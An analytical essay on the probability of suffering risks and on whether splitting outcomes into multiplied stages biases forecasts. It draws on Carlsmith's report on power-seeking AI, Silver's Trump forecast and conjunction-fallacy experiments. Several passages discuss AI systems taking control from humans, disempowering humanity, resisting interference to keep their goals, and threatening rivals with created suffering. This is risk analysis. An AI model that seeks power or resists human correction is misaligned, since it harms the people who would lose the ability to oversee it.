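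The broad definition makes it easier to argue that s-risks are probable, but harder to argue that they are a top priority. Sotala and Gloor accept that a classical utilitarian might tolerate astronomical suffering for the sake of much more happiness. Someone with that view could agree that s-risks in the broad sense are likely and still care more about extinction. Definitions do not explain the whole gap, because Daniel introduces s-risks as outcomes worse than extinction, yet thinks they are nearly as likely as extinction by AI.

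### Daniel's parity argument

Daniel was speaking to effective altruists, many of whom already worried that superintelligent AI might kill everyone. He argued that they had already accepted the strangest part of the case for s-risks. Superintelligence would bring other technologies, including space colonisation, and most theories of mind allow for sentient machines. Daniel concluded that s-risks require no technology beyond what people worried about AI were already considering, and that anyone who took extinction from AI seriously but not s-risks had the burden of proof.

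Daniel distinguished this from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should obey religious commands because even a tiny chance of hell is too terrible to accept. That kind of argument can succeed with any probability above zero. Daniel claimed that the probability of an s-risk is substantial, so his argument fails if the extra conditions for an s-risk make that probability very small.

Let T stand for an AI system taking control from humans. Then:

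P(extinction by AI) = P(T) × P(extinction|T)

P(s-risk after an AI takeover) = P(T) × P(s-risk|T)

P(T) appears in both lines, so dividing the second by the first cancels it. This is the sound part of Daniel's argument. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction should lower both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio depends only on how likely an s-risk is, compared with extinction, once an AI system has taken over.

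An AI system could cause extinction without creating any minds, by killing people or using up what they need to live. An s-risk after a takeover requires an astronomical number of victims, and on most of the AI routes they would be digital. Daniel himself names artificial sentience, alongside superintelligence, as one of the two developments to watch. Someone who is certain that computers will never feel anything can still expect an AI system to kill everyone. Daniel could fairly reply that people worried about AI had already discussed artificial sentience, and that Bostrom even had a name, "mindcrime", for the mistreatment of simulated minds, but their fear of extinction need not depend on that possibility.

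This condition may not reduce the probability by much, since most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought digital minds were possible in principle. But the system would also have to create vast numbers of them, and they would have to suffer severely. Suppose, again only for illustration, that after a takeover the chance of enough expansion or computing power is 0.8, the chance that digital minds are possible and the system creates vast numbers of them is 0.25, the chance that they suffer severely is 0.2, and the chance that nobody stops it is 0.9. The product of these numbers is 3.6%.

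Extinction isn't certain after a takeover either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts its probability at about 25%. With his figure, the s-risk in this example is about seven times less likely than extinction. If a takeover always killed everyone, the s-risk would be about 28 times less likely. Under that assumption, a gap of 100 times would require a product of 1%. Four further conditions with probabilities of slightly under a third each would give that product, and it would be hard to call those estimates unreasonable.

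People who say that s-risks are much less likely than extinction therefore have less to prove than Daniel suggests, but those who treat extinction from AI as a serious danger and s-risks as a fantasy still have a lot to prove. To show that s-risks are a million times less likely, they would need about a dozen further conditions, each with a probability of one third, or a strong argument that one particular condition is close to impossible.

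Two complications favour Daniel. First, the calculation leaves out futures in which humans stay in charge and cause the suffering, for instance by exploiting digital workers or by giving a cruel ruler control of obedient AI systems. Including these futures raises the probability of an s-risk but not of an AI takeover. Second, extinction and astronomical suffering can both happen, as 80,000 Hours notes, so a higher chance of extinction by AI does not necessarily make s-risks less likely.

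### The same steps in the case for a vast good future

Many people who dismiss s-risks as speculative also believe that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because the future could contain an enormous number of happy people. That belief depends on many of the same assumptions, including that humanity or its successors will survive, spread beyond Earth, and sustain a population far larger than today's. Althaus and Gloor complain that discussions of the future often consider only extinction and utopia, although survival doesn't guarantee a good future.

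Let V stand for a future with a vast population. The probability of a vast good future is P(V) × P(good|V), and the probability of a vast future with astronomical suffering is P(V) × P(astronomical suffering|V). Doubts about survival or settlement lower P(V), which makes both futures less likely by the same proportion. These doubts therefore give no reason to prefer working towards a vast good future over preventing astronomical suffering.

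According to Aird's database, Ord gives about a 50% chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. If that future involves settling space, as seems likely, then Ord's estimate implies that the chance of settlement is at least about 50%. Someone who accepts this cannot dismiss s-risks by calling space settlement far-fetched. They could still argue that people powerful enough to settle space would almost certainly use that power well.

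80,000 Hours reasons this way. It argues in its profile that if humans avoid extinction, technological progress will plausibly continue and they will probably settle space in some sense, so it accepts that the future could be astronomically good or bad. It thinks the worst outcomes are unlikely for reasons that apply later in the chain: there may be strong incentives to prevent them, and agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. A sceptic who believes in a great future should argue this way, and the strength of the argument depends on whether very bad futures are easier to reach than very good ones.

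The consistency point has limits, however. A person may want to prevent extinction simply because it would kill eight billion people, which doesn't depend on space settlement, digital minds or the distant future. A vast good future may also depend less on digital sentience than a vast bad one, because it could consist of biological people living around many stars. Someone who thinks digital minds can't be sentient would rule out most of the routes to astronomical suffering but perhaps only part of the hoped-for happiness, though the spread of wildlife would remain a danger.

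### Discounting both

Thorstad offers a way to be consistent without taking s-risks more seriously, which is to stop assuming that the future is likely to be vast. In the simplest version of his model, humanity faces the same risk r of an existential catastrophe every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries in expectation, compared with 99 if the risk is 1%. A higher risk therefore makes the expected future shorter and less valuable, yet people who say that existential risk is very high often conclude that reducing it is astronomically important.

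If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, counting both this century and the expected future after it, so the gain is f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only v, the value of one century. That is a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives, but it isn't astronomical. The main way to restore the larger figure is to assume that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which is the "time of perils" hypothesis that Thorstad doubts.

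The same persistent danger would also make s-risks less likely. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 11%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 5 billion. Astronomical suffering would hardly be worth thinking about if it required ten thousand years of preparation. A critic can therefore discount both vast futures and focus on problems whose effects are easier to see.

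This position is coherent, but the calculation doesn't fully apply to s-risks. Existential catastrophes include AI takeovers, which would end human control without ending technology. Some of the probability that shortens humanity's future in Thorstad's model therefore belongs to futures in which astronomical suffering is still possible. Astronomical suffering might also arise in less than ten thousand years. On the less demanding definitions, computers running on the Sun's energy could be enough to produce it, and a superintelligent system might build them fairly quickly. Discounting weakens the concern about suffering spread across galaxies much more than the concern about suffering around one star.

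### What acting on the risk requires

Even a quite probable s-risk would give nobody a reason to act if nobody knew how to reduce it. Sotala and Gloor say that a risk merits work only if it is severe, has a reasonable probability, and can be reduced by that work. Christiano guessed that the available ways of reducing s-risks were about 10 times less effective than those for other existential risks. Combined with his factor of 100, this makes the same effort about 1,000 times less likely to prevent an s-risk, so an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times worse than other existential risks to deserve priority.

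An action helps only if people can predict its effects well enough to know they are making things better, and if those effects last until they matter. DiGiovanni discusses the objection, known as cluelessness, that the probability of s-risks may depend on factors that people today cannot judge. A small improvement might grow over time, but unforeseen events could also stop it or make it harmful.

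His reply is to look for actions that affect which persistent state the world enters. Suppose that it will soon enter one of two such states, A or B, and that astronomical suffering has a probability of a in the first and b in the second. If an action moves a probability of d from A to B, then:

reduction in risk = d × (a − b)

If a is 3%, b is 1% and d is a tenth of a percentage point, the action lowers the risk by 1 in 50,000. To judge the action, we only need to know how it changes the relative odds of A and B in the near future and which of the two is more dangerous. We don't have to trace its effects over thousands of years.

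AI is the main candidate for fixing the direction of the future. DiGiovanni argues that an AI system with a goal will generally try to keep it, because the system judges any change by the goal it already has. The first system able to defeat its rivals and resist human interference could therefore keep the future on one course for a very long time. Such a system may arrive soon. The 59 people surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. A short wait makes near-term effects easier to predict, but leaves less time to find out which AI systems would be safer.

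People might still confuse the safer state with the more dangerous one. If the chance of this is q, and the size of the difference is the same either way, the expected reduction becomes:

d × (a − b) × (1 − 2q)

If q is 0.4, the expected benefit falls by four-fifths, and if q is 0.5, it falls to zero. This is a serious concern even for work that sounds obviously useful, such as AI alignment. DiGiovanni points out that better alignment could prevent an indifferent AI system from creating suffering minds, but it could also give a cruel ruler an obedient system, or bring AI close enough to human values that a small mistake would be disastrous. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, and prefers narrower measures, such as making AI systems less prone to destructive conflict.

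The state also has to last. If it had a 10% chance of ending each century, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Extinction doesn't require this further assumption, because it is permanent. But preventing extinction does not make the world permanently safe, which is why surviving one dangerous century has only modest value in Thorstad's model.

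Another approach is to leave the decisions to later generations, who will know more, and to help them make good ones. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against risking immense suffering. This requires less foresight about particular technologies, but the norms must survive and reach whoever ends up with the power. Lobbying efforts may also cancel each other out if one group opposes space exploration to prevent suffering while another supports it in the hope of building a great civilisation. Both groups would then do better to agree on a safer way of settling space.

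All these conditions reduce the expected benefit of acting, but they do not make astronomical suffering less likely. Showing that nobody can predict the effects of present choices gives a reason to spend money elsewhere, but the danger might be just as large.

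## Does splitting an outcome into stages make it look too unlikely?

The five-step example put the probability of astronomical suffering at 1.25%, although none of its steps was far-fetched. That may simply be what the assumptions imply, but almost any event, including one that goes on to happen, looks improbable once someone divides it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a number that is much too small. He says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else does.

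### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: a free-for-all among the candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

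By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but bettors on prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since things with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. He objects to the six stages because they implied that a candidate who had survived the scrutiny, the early votes and the winnowing would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the last two.

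Silver soon moved away from that implication. Morris (2016) reports that Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January. The original scheme would have given 12.5% only after three successes, and the third stage, the voting in Iowa and New Hampshire, had not yet happened. So Silver must already have thought the remaining stages were easier than coin tosses.

In a post-mortem that May, Silver suggested he should have started at 10 to 12%. That corresponds to roughly 70% for each stage instead of 50%, so a fairly small change in each guess makes the final figure about seven times larger. Wang (2016) argued in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them without building a real statistical model. If so, the main problem was that the six numbers were guesses, and a single guess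 at the overall probability might have been just as bad.

### Three ways for the product to come out too low

Yudkowsky thinks the most important error is failing to update on the earlier stages. Silver knew that each probability must assume the earlier stages have happened, but Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver thought about the spring of 2016, he was still picturing the Trump of the previous summer, whom he expected to fade. Even people who try to follow the rule find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one.

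Suppose, for example, that the beans in a jar of jelly beans are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first bean drawn is blue is one third. Someone who multiplies one third by itself a hundred times will conclude that drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is practically impossible. But if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is still one third.

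A product can also be too low because it treats an optional stage as required. Yudkowsky doesn't think this played a critical role in Silver's forecast, though it may have mattered more than he allows. Trump won enough delegates before the convention that there was no fight there, and the sixth stage never took place. Suppose that a majority of delegates would have settled the nomination, and that the convention mattered only if Trump fell short. Keeping both of Silver's 50% figures, the probability of success after the first four stages is then:

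0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

This is almost exactly the market price. Yudkowsky explains the same price by raising the probabilities of the two stages to about 90% and 80%. The market price was inconsistent with the 25%, but it doesn't show whether Silver had updated too little or had required a stage that Trump could skip.

Finally, people tend to pick probabilities near the middle of the scale. If they hesitate to go much above 0.9 for anything, a long enough list of stages will make any outcome look improbable, even when they choose every number themselves. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.9 and someone divides it into 24 stages. Giving each stage 0.95 sounds confident, but the product is only 0.29. Each stage would need a probability of about 0.996 for the product to be 0.9. Few people would assign a probability that high to all 24 stages, especially if they had read about the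 dangers of overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to add stages.

These errors need different remedies. A long list of stages does no harm if the later probabilities rise as they should once the earlier stages are assumed. But even a short list can mislead if the outcome could happen without one of its stages.

### A hidden cause, worked through

The jelly beans are an extreme case, because one observation settles everything. More often, a common cause makes several steps more likely without guaranteeing any of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is favourable, and that in a favourable world each of four steps has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has a 20% chance.

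The average probability of a step, taken on its own, is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

Someone who multiplies this average four times gets 0.34⁴, or 1.3%. The correct calculation works out the probability of all four steps in each kind of world and then combines the results:

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.1325

The answer is 13%, which is ten times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable world. The table shows this calculation step by step.

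| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance that the world is favourable, once the step has happened | Correct running product | Running product using 0.34 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 84% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 96% | 15% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 99% | 13% | 1.3% |

Each step that happens is evidence that the world is favourable, which makes the next step more likely. By the fourth step, the probability has risen from 0.34 to 0.87. Someone estimating that step in advance might think 0.87 is reckless, because the step looks unlikely on its own, and might lower it to 0.5 or 0.6 to be safe.

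Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps can also make an outcome look too likely, if a hidden cause helps one step and hinders another. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds the first step has a 0.9 chance and the second has a 0.2 chance, while in the other half the figures are reversed. Each step has an average probability of 0.55, and multiplying the averages gives about 30%. But the chance of both steps happening is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, in either kind of world.

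### The case for multiplying anyway

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer however many stages there are. The hidden-cause table is an example of multiplying in stages. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly unfortunate, because it suggests that listing stages is itself the mistake.

Yudkowsky's other main example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will eventually live again. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance of its failing in a society that had not collapsed. He also gave a fairly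 low probability to a simulation of his brain being too expensive to run, because a society that could create one would probably have cheap computers. He did not think he had left out any important alternative route. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the protective chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

Kaufman also conceded that it is very hard to think as if one had watched a series of surprises happen, and that this is a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. The first version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing, which he later corrected. One reader still doubted the conditioning. The estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful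 industry, that would also reduce most of the later dangers. The reader doubted that anyone could adjust some thirty probabilities for every such possibility.

Kaufman nonetheless thinks that staging is usually a good idea. People have little to go on when they guess at something large and uncertain, and listing the steps helps them notice what has to go right. Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something. They estimate the share that gets through each step and multiply the shares together. He says these estimates are much better than guesses at the overall rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, also recalled that the best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

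These are good reasons to think that staging can work, but they come from subjects where estimates are easier to check. A business can count how many visitors get through each step, and tournament forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right. There is no comparable data on how often civilisations neglect their digital minds.

Kaufman also complained that two examples are not enough to show that a method fails, and he is clearly right. People remember Silver's forecast because Trump won, but they have mostly forgotten the staged arguments against candidates who lost. The cryonics estimate has no outcome yet. To find a general bias, someone would have to collect staged forecasts before the outcomes were known and compare them with direct forecasts of the same events. Laboratory findings on how people judge compound events help a little, but they involve much simpler cases.

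The dispute has since moved to AI. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The blogger argued that each figure already assumed the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, answered that calling an estimate conditional does not make it conditional. He imagined splitting humanity's survival into a hundred yearly stages and giving each one 99% because that feels reasonable. Multiplying those figures leaves a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

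That example shows that splitting an outcome into stages can mislead alarmists as well as sceptics. It splits survival, which makes disaster look too likely. Splitting an outcome lowers its estimated probability, so it is useful to split the opposite outcome too and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Harms also points out that the five stages leave out some routes to disaster. The blogger gave a separate 8% probability to disaster from people deliberately misusing AI, which is three times the probability of the whole chain.

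### Carlsmith's reviewers

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rare chance to compare many people's estimates for the same stages. Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and multiplied his probabilities to get about 5%. Reviewers then gave their own figures, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table compares his estimates with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism.

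| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 90% | 30% |
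| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's result is more than 200,000 times as high as Thorstad's. Comparing their estimates stage by stage shows that they hardly differ about whether the technology is coming or whether losing control would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely dangerous ones are to disempower everyone. The best thing about staging is that it shows which premises to examine to settle a disagreement, even if the product of the probabilities is inaccurate.

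Kokotajlo's answers raise more doubt. They multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and said he was worried about the multi-stage fallacy. Some of the difference could come from disasters that the six premises don't cover.

Another reviewer, Nate Soares, who runs the institute where Harms works, objected more generally that if people try to look reasonably uncertain by putting each step near 50%, six steps will pull almost any answer towards 1 in 64, and three will pull it towards 1 in 8. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% reflected little more than this. Soares's own quick figures for the six premises gave 69%, while his estimate from three had been 77%. He took even this gap as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the problem.

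Carlsmith responded that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain. A prediction that someone will win the lottery, be hit by lightning and meet a shark on the same day needs three separate small probabilities. But if one underlying fact affects several steps, the argument should state that fact as a premise. For Trump, one would estimate how likely he was to be an unusually good campaigner, and then how likely he was to win the nomination with and without that skill. The correct calculation with the hidden cause follows this method.

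In 2023 one defender of the multiple-stage fallacy looked for such common causes in the reviewers' answers. The analyst converted each probability into log-odds, a scale that spreads out values close to 0% and 100%, and then calculated the correlation between reviewers' answers to each pair of premises. Most of the correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who thought one step likely also tended to think other steps likely. The analyst suggested that a few broad beliefs explained this. For example, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think both that safe AI is hard to build and that a dangerous system could take over quickly.

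Suppose two reviewers are equally likely to be right, and one gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9 while the other gives each 0.3. Averaging their answers at every step and then multiplying gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But their overall probabilities are 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. Which reviewer is right is a hidden cause that links the steps. If the early steps happen, that is evidence for the reviewer who expected them, so the later steps become more likely too.

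The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in the correlations. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the significance test wrongly assumed that the correlations were independent of one another. The analyst also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to spread Soares's combined answers across several premises. The analyst was 75% confident that the overall argument was largely correct, but knew of no good evidence that splitting an outcome into stages produces answers that are too low in practice. A separate analysis, using another survey about the same six premises, also found more correlation than chance would produce. But most of it involved a single step, and its author still thought it reasonable to treat the steps as independent.

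A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, reviewed the report in 2022 and 2023. Multiplying their median answers to the six premises gives about 0.2%, while their median overall probability was 1%. The forecasters need not have made any error, because the median of several products generally differs from the product of the medians. But the gap shows that multiplying a group's median answers for each step can misrepresent its members' overall opinion by a factor of five.

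### A forecast for 2043

A staged forecast from 2023 is unusually explicit about its inputs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this is a much higher bar than massive progress, or even than superhuman AI that is expensive to run. They split its arrival by 2043 into ten steps:

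| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running them falls below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
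| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. One critic objected that the estimate needlessly required every step to succeed, because an exceptional success in one area can make up for a disappointment in another. Better algorithms, for example, could reduce the need for cheaper chips. AI systems that were good at research might also speed up most of the other steps. Sanders replied that the figures already allowed for this, and that some of them would have been far lower if he and Allyn-Feuer had not assumed success at the earlier steps. Another critic argued that anyone who multiplies six conditional estimates has only an 8% chance of underestimating none of them, a figure the critic got by multiplying six invented probabilities.

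Events by late 2026 had clearly raised the first input. AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. A 40% chance that the algorithms will still be missing in 2043 now looks much too high. The input for chips and power should rise as well, since the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. The input for the learning step has probably risen too, but by less, because Sanders's main worry was that systems would need slow practice in the physical world, and success in mathematics and software doesn't remove that worry. The $25 threshold is harder to assess, because nobody can price a system that does nearly all human work before one exists.

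Suppose the algorithms step rises to 95% and the steps for learning and for chips and power both rise to 80%. These illustrative figures raise the product from 0.4% to 2.2%, which is more than five times higher but still low. The result now depends mostly on whether the other seven inputs should stay the same. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conditioned correctly in 2023, the arrival of the algorithms alone shouldn't change the later figures, which already assumed it. If Yudkowsky is right about how people reason, many of those who accepted the original numbers will now want to raise the later ones too. The forecast has not failed yet, and it could stand until 2043.

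### The chain for suffering risks

All three errors could affect the worked chain for astronomical suffering. Some of its steps are not needed on every route. Digital sentience, for example, is not needed if the suffering comes from the spread of wildlife. Four of the chain's five probabilities are exactly 0.5, which looks very much like drift towards the middle. It is less obvious how much the probabilities of the later steps should rise once the earlier ones have happened.

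If a civilisation has settled space, created vast numbers of digital minds, and let them suffer severely, whoever is in charge probably doesn't care much about digital minds. The chain gives a 0.5 chance that nobody corrects the problem. That might be sensible if we knew nothing else about the civilisation, but this one has already neglected those minds on an enormous scale. The chain's probabilities are supposed to be conditional on the earlier stages, so the 0.5 should already allow for this neglect, but it is easy to choose that number while picturing people much like ourselves.

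Carlsmith's remedy is to make the common cause explicit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that those in charge are indifferent to digital minds, and that their attitude affects three of the five steps as follows:

| Step | If they are indifferent | If they are not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They create digital minds in vast numbers | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Those minds suffer severely | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
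| Nobody corrects this later | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

I have chosen the figures so that the averages match the original chain.

 Multiplying those averages, together with the 0.5 each for space settlement and for the possibility of digital sentience, gives 1.25% as before. The correct calculation for the three linked steps is:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.108

With the other two steps, the result is 2.7%, slightly more than double the earlier figure. Once the minds are suffering, the chance that nobody corrects it is 0.83 rather than 0.5.

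This correction is much smaller than the factor of ten in the earlier example, because the common cause affects fewer steps and leaves some of them fairly unlikely. Whether digital sentience is possible is a fact about consciousness that no civilisation's values can change, so critics can reasonably treat that step as independent, however strongly the other steps are correlated.

Some common causes would lower the result. Perhaps only a careful, cooperative civilisation could settle space, and such a civilisation would also be less likely to mistreat the minds it creates. Suppose that half of all possible civilisations are careful, with a 0.7 chance of settling space and a 0.1 chance of letting digital minds suffer severely, while the careless half have a 0.3 chance of each. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.2, but the probability of both steps is 8% instead of 10%. If nothing else changes,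 the chain's result falls from 1.25% to 1%. Indifference probably has a larger effect, since it bears directly on three of the steps. A takeover by an AI system would also weaken the link between carefulness and expansion, because such a system could settle space without cooperating with anyone.

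## How well do people judge chains and alternatives?

Most people judge suffering risks by how likely they sound, rather than by multiplying probabilities. They may hear a story about a cruel ruler or a simulated world, or a list of things that could go wrong. Critics of s-risks can cite experiments in which people overrated the likelihood of detailed stories, while defenders can cite experiments in which people underrated the likelihood of outcomes that could come about in several ways.

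### Detailed stories

The best-known of these experiments is about a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. But it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

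Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by judging how well each statement fits their picture of Linda. She doesn't sound like a bank teller, and adding feminism improves the fit. When they dropped the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. Expertise didn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by how likely they were. With a blood clot in the lung, for example, partial paralysis is unusual and shortness of breath is typical. When the list included the unusual symptom both alone and paired with a typical one, the physicians ranked the pair as more likely 91% of the time on average.

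The experiment closest to the debate about s-risks took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, so adding a condition more than tripled the estimate. The effect was smaller when students estimated the probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

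In both cases the extra event supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman found that a suggested motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act, sounds fairly likely itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Some s-risk scenarios fit this description well. It is hard to see why an AI system would fill a star system with suffering until someone adds that the system is threatening a rival that cares about suffering. Adding the threat makes the outcome easier to believe, even though it limits the claim to one way the outcome could happen.

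The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% was too low. A critic will naturally conclude that 0.47% was too high. But perhaps the forecasters who were not told about Poland failed to think of it, and their 0.14% was too low. A defender of s-risks could similarly argue that people who dismiss astronomical suffering before hearing how it might happen underestimate its probability.

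### Did the participants misunderstand the question?

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this field do not violate probability theory. On a strict frequentist view, probabilities apply only to events that repeat, so they do not apply to a single case like Linda. Other psychologists later tested people on everyday weather events, which do repeat, and found the conjunction fallacy just as often. The objection would not help critics of s-risks much, because the future also happens only once, and on this view it would be meaningless to call s-risks improbable.

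Participants may also have misread the question. Tentori (2020), in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, reviews three possible misreadings: they may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist", "probable" to mean "plausible", or "and" to mean "or", as in an invitation to "friends and colleagues". Researchers responded by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, offering bets for real money, and reminding people that both events had to happen. These changes reduced the errors but did not remove them. Tentori concludes that the original rates were somewhat inflated, but that a suitable scenario with careful wording can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgements. Misreading is also a poor explanation for the forecasters' answers. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*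 that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages helps much more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error, and only 11% did when they first had to say how many of the men were over 55. Counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Someone thinking about s-risks could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and count the ones that fit each description. This would keep the answers consistent, but it would provide no evidence about how many futures fit either description.

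An added detail misleads people more when the evidence supports it, even if another detail is more probable. In one of the experiments Tentori describes, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose whether O. was most likely to be an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons, or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People generally think O. is more likely to own an umbrella than to give lessons. Yet of those who wrongly chose one of the longer descriptions, 83% chose the music lessons, the detail that the violin degree supported. This is a particular danger with s-risk scenarios, because in a good scenario each step helps to explain the next.

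### Bets on chains and on alternatives

Linda's description gains only one condition, whereas the critique of s-risks concerns longer chains. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested these by asking people to choose between bets such as the following:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ = 47.8% |
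| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52.2% |

The players put each marble back before drawing again. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. They picked the worse bet both times. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the chance of red on each draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

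This experiment supports both sides about equally. Someone who judges the five-step chain by feel will probably put its probability above 1.25%. Someone who hears of several routes, each with a probability of a few percent, will probably put the total too close to the probability of a single route. However, the bets differed by only about two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the bias but reveal little about its size. The players also had independent draws with exactly known probabilities, which nobody has when judging the far future.

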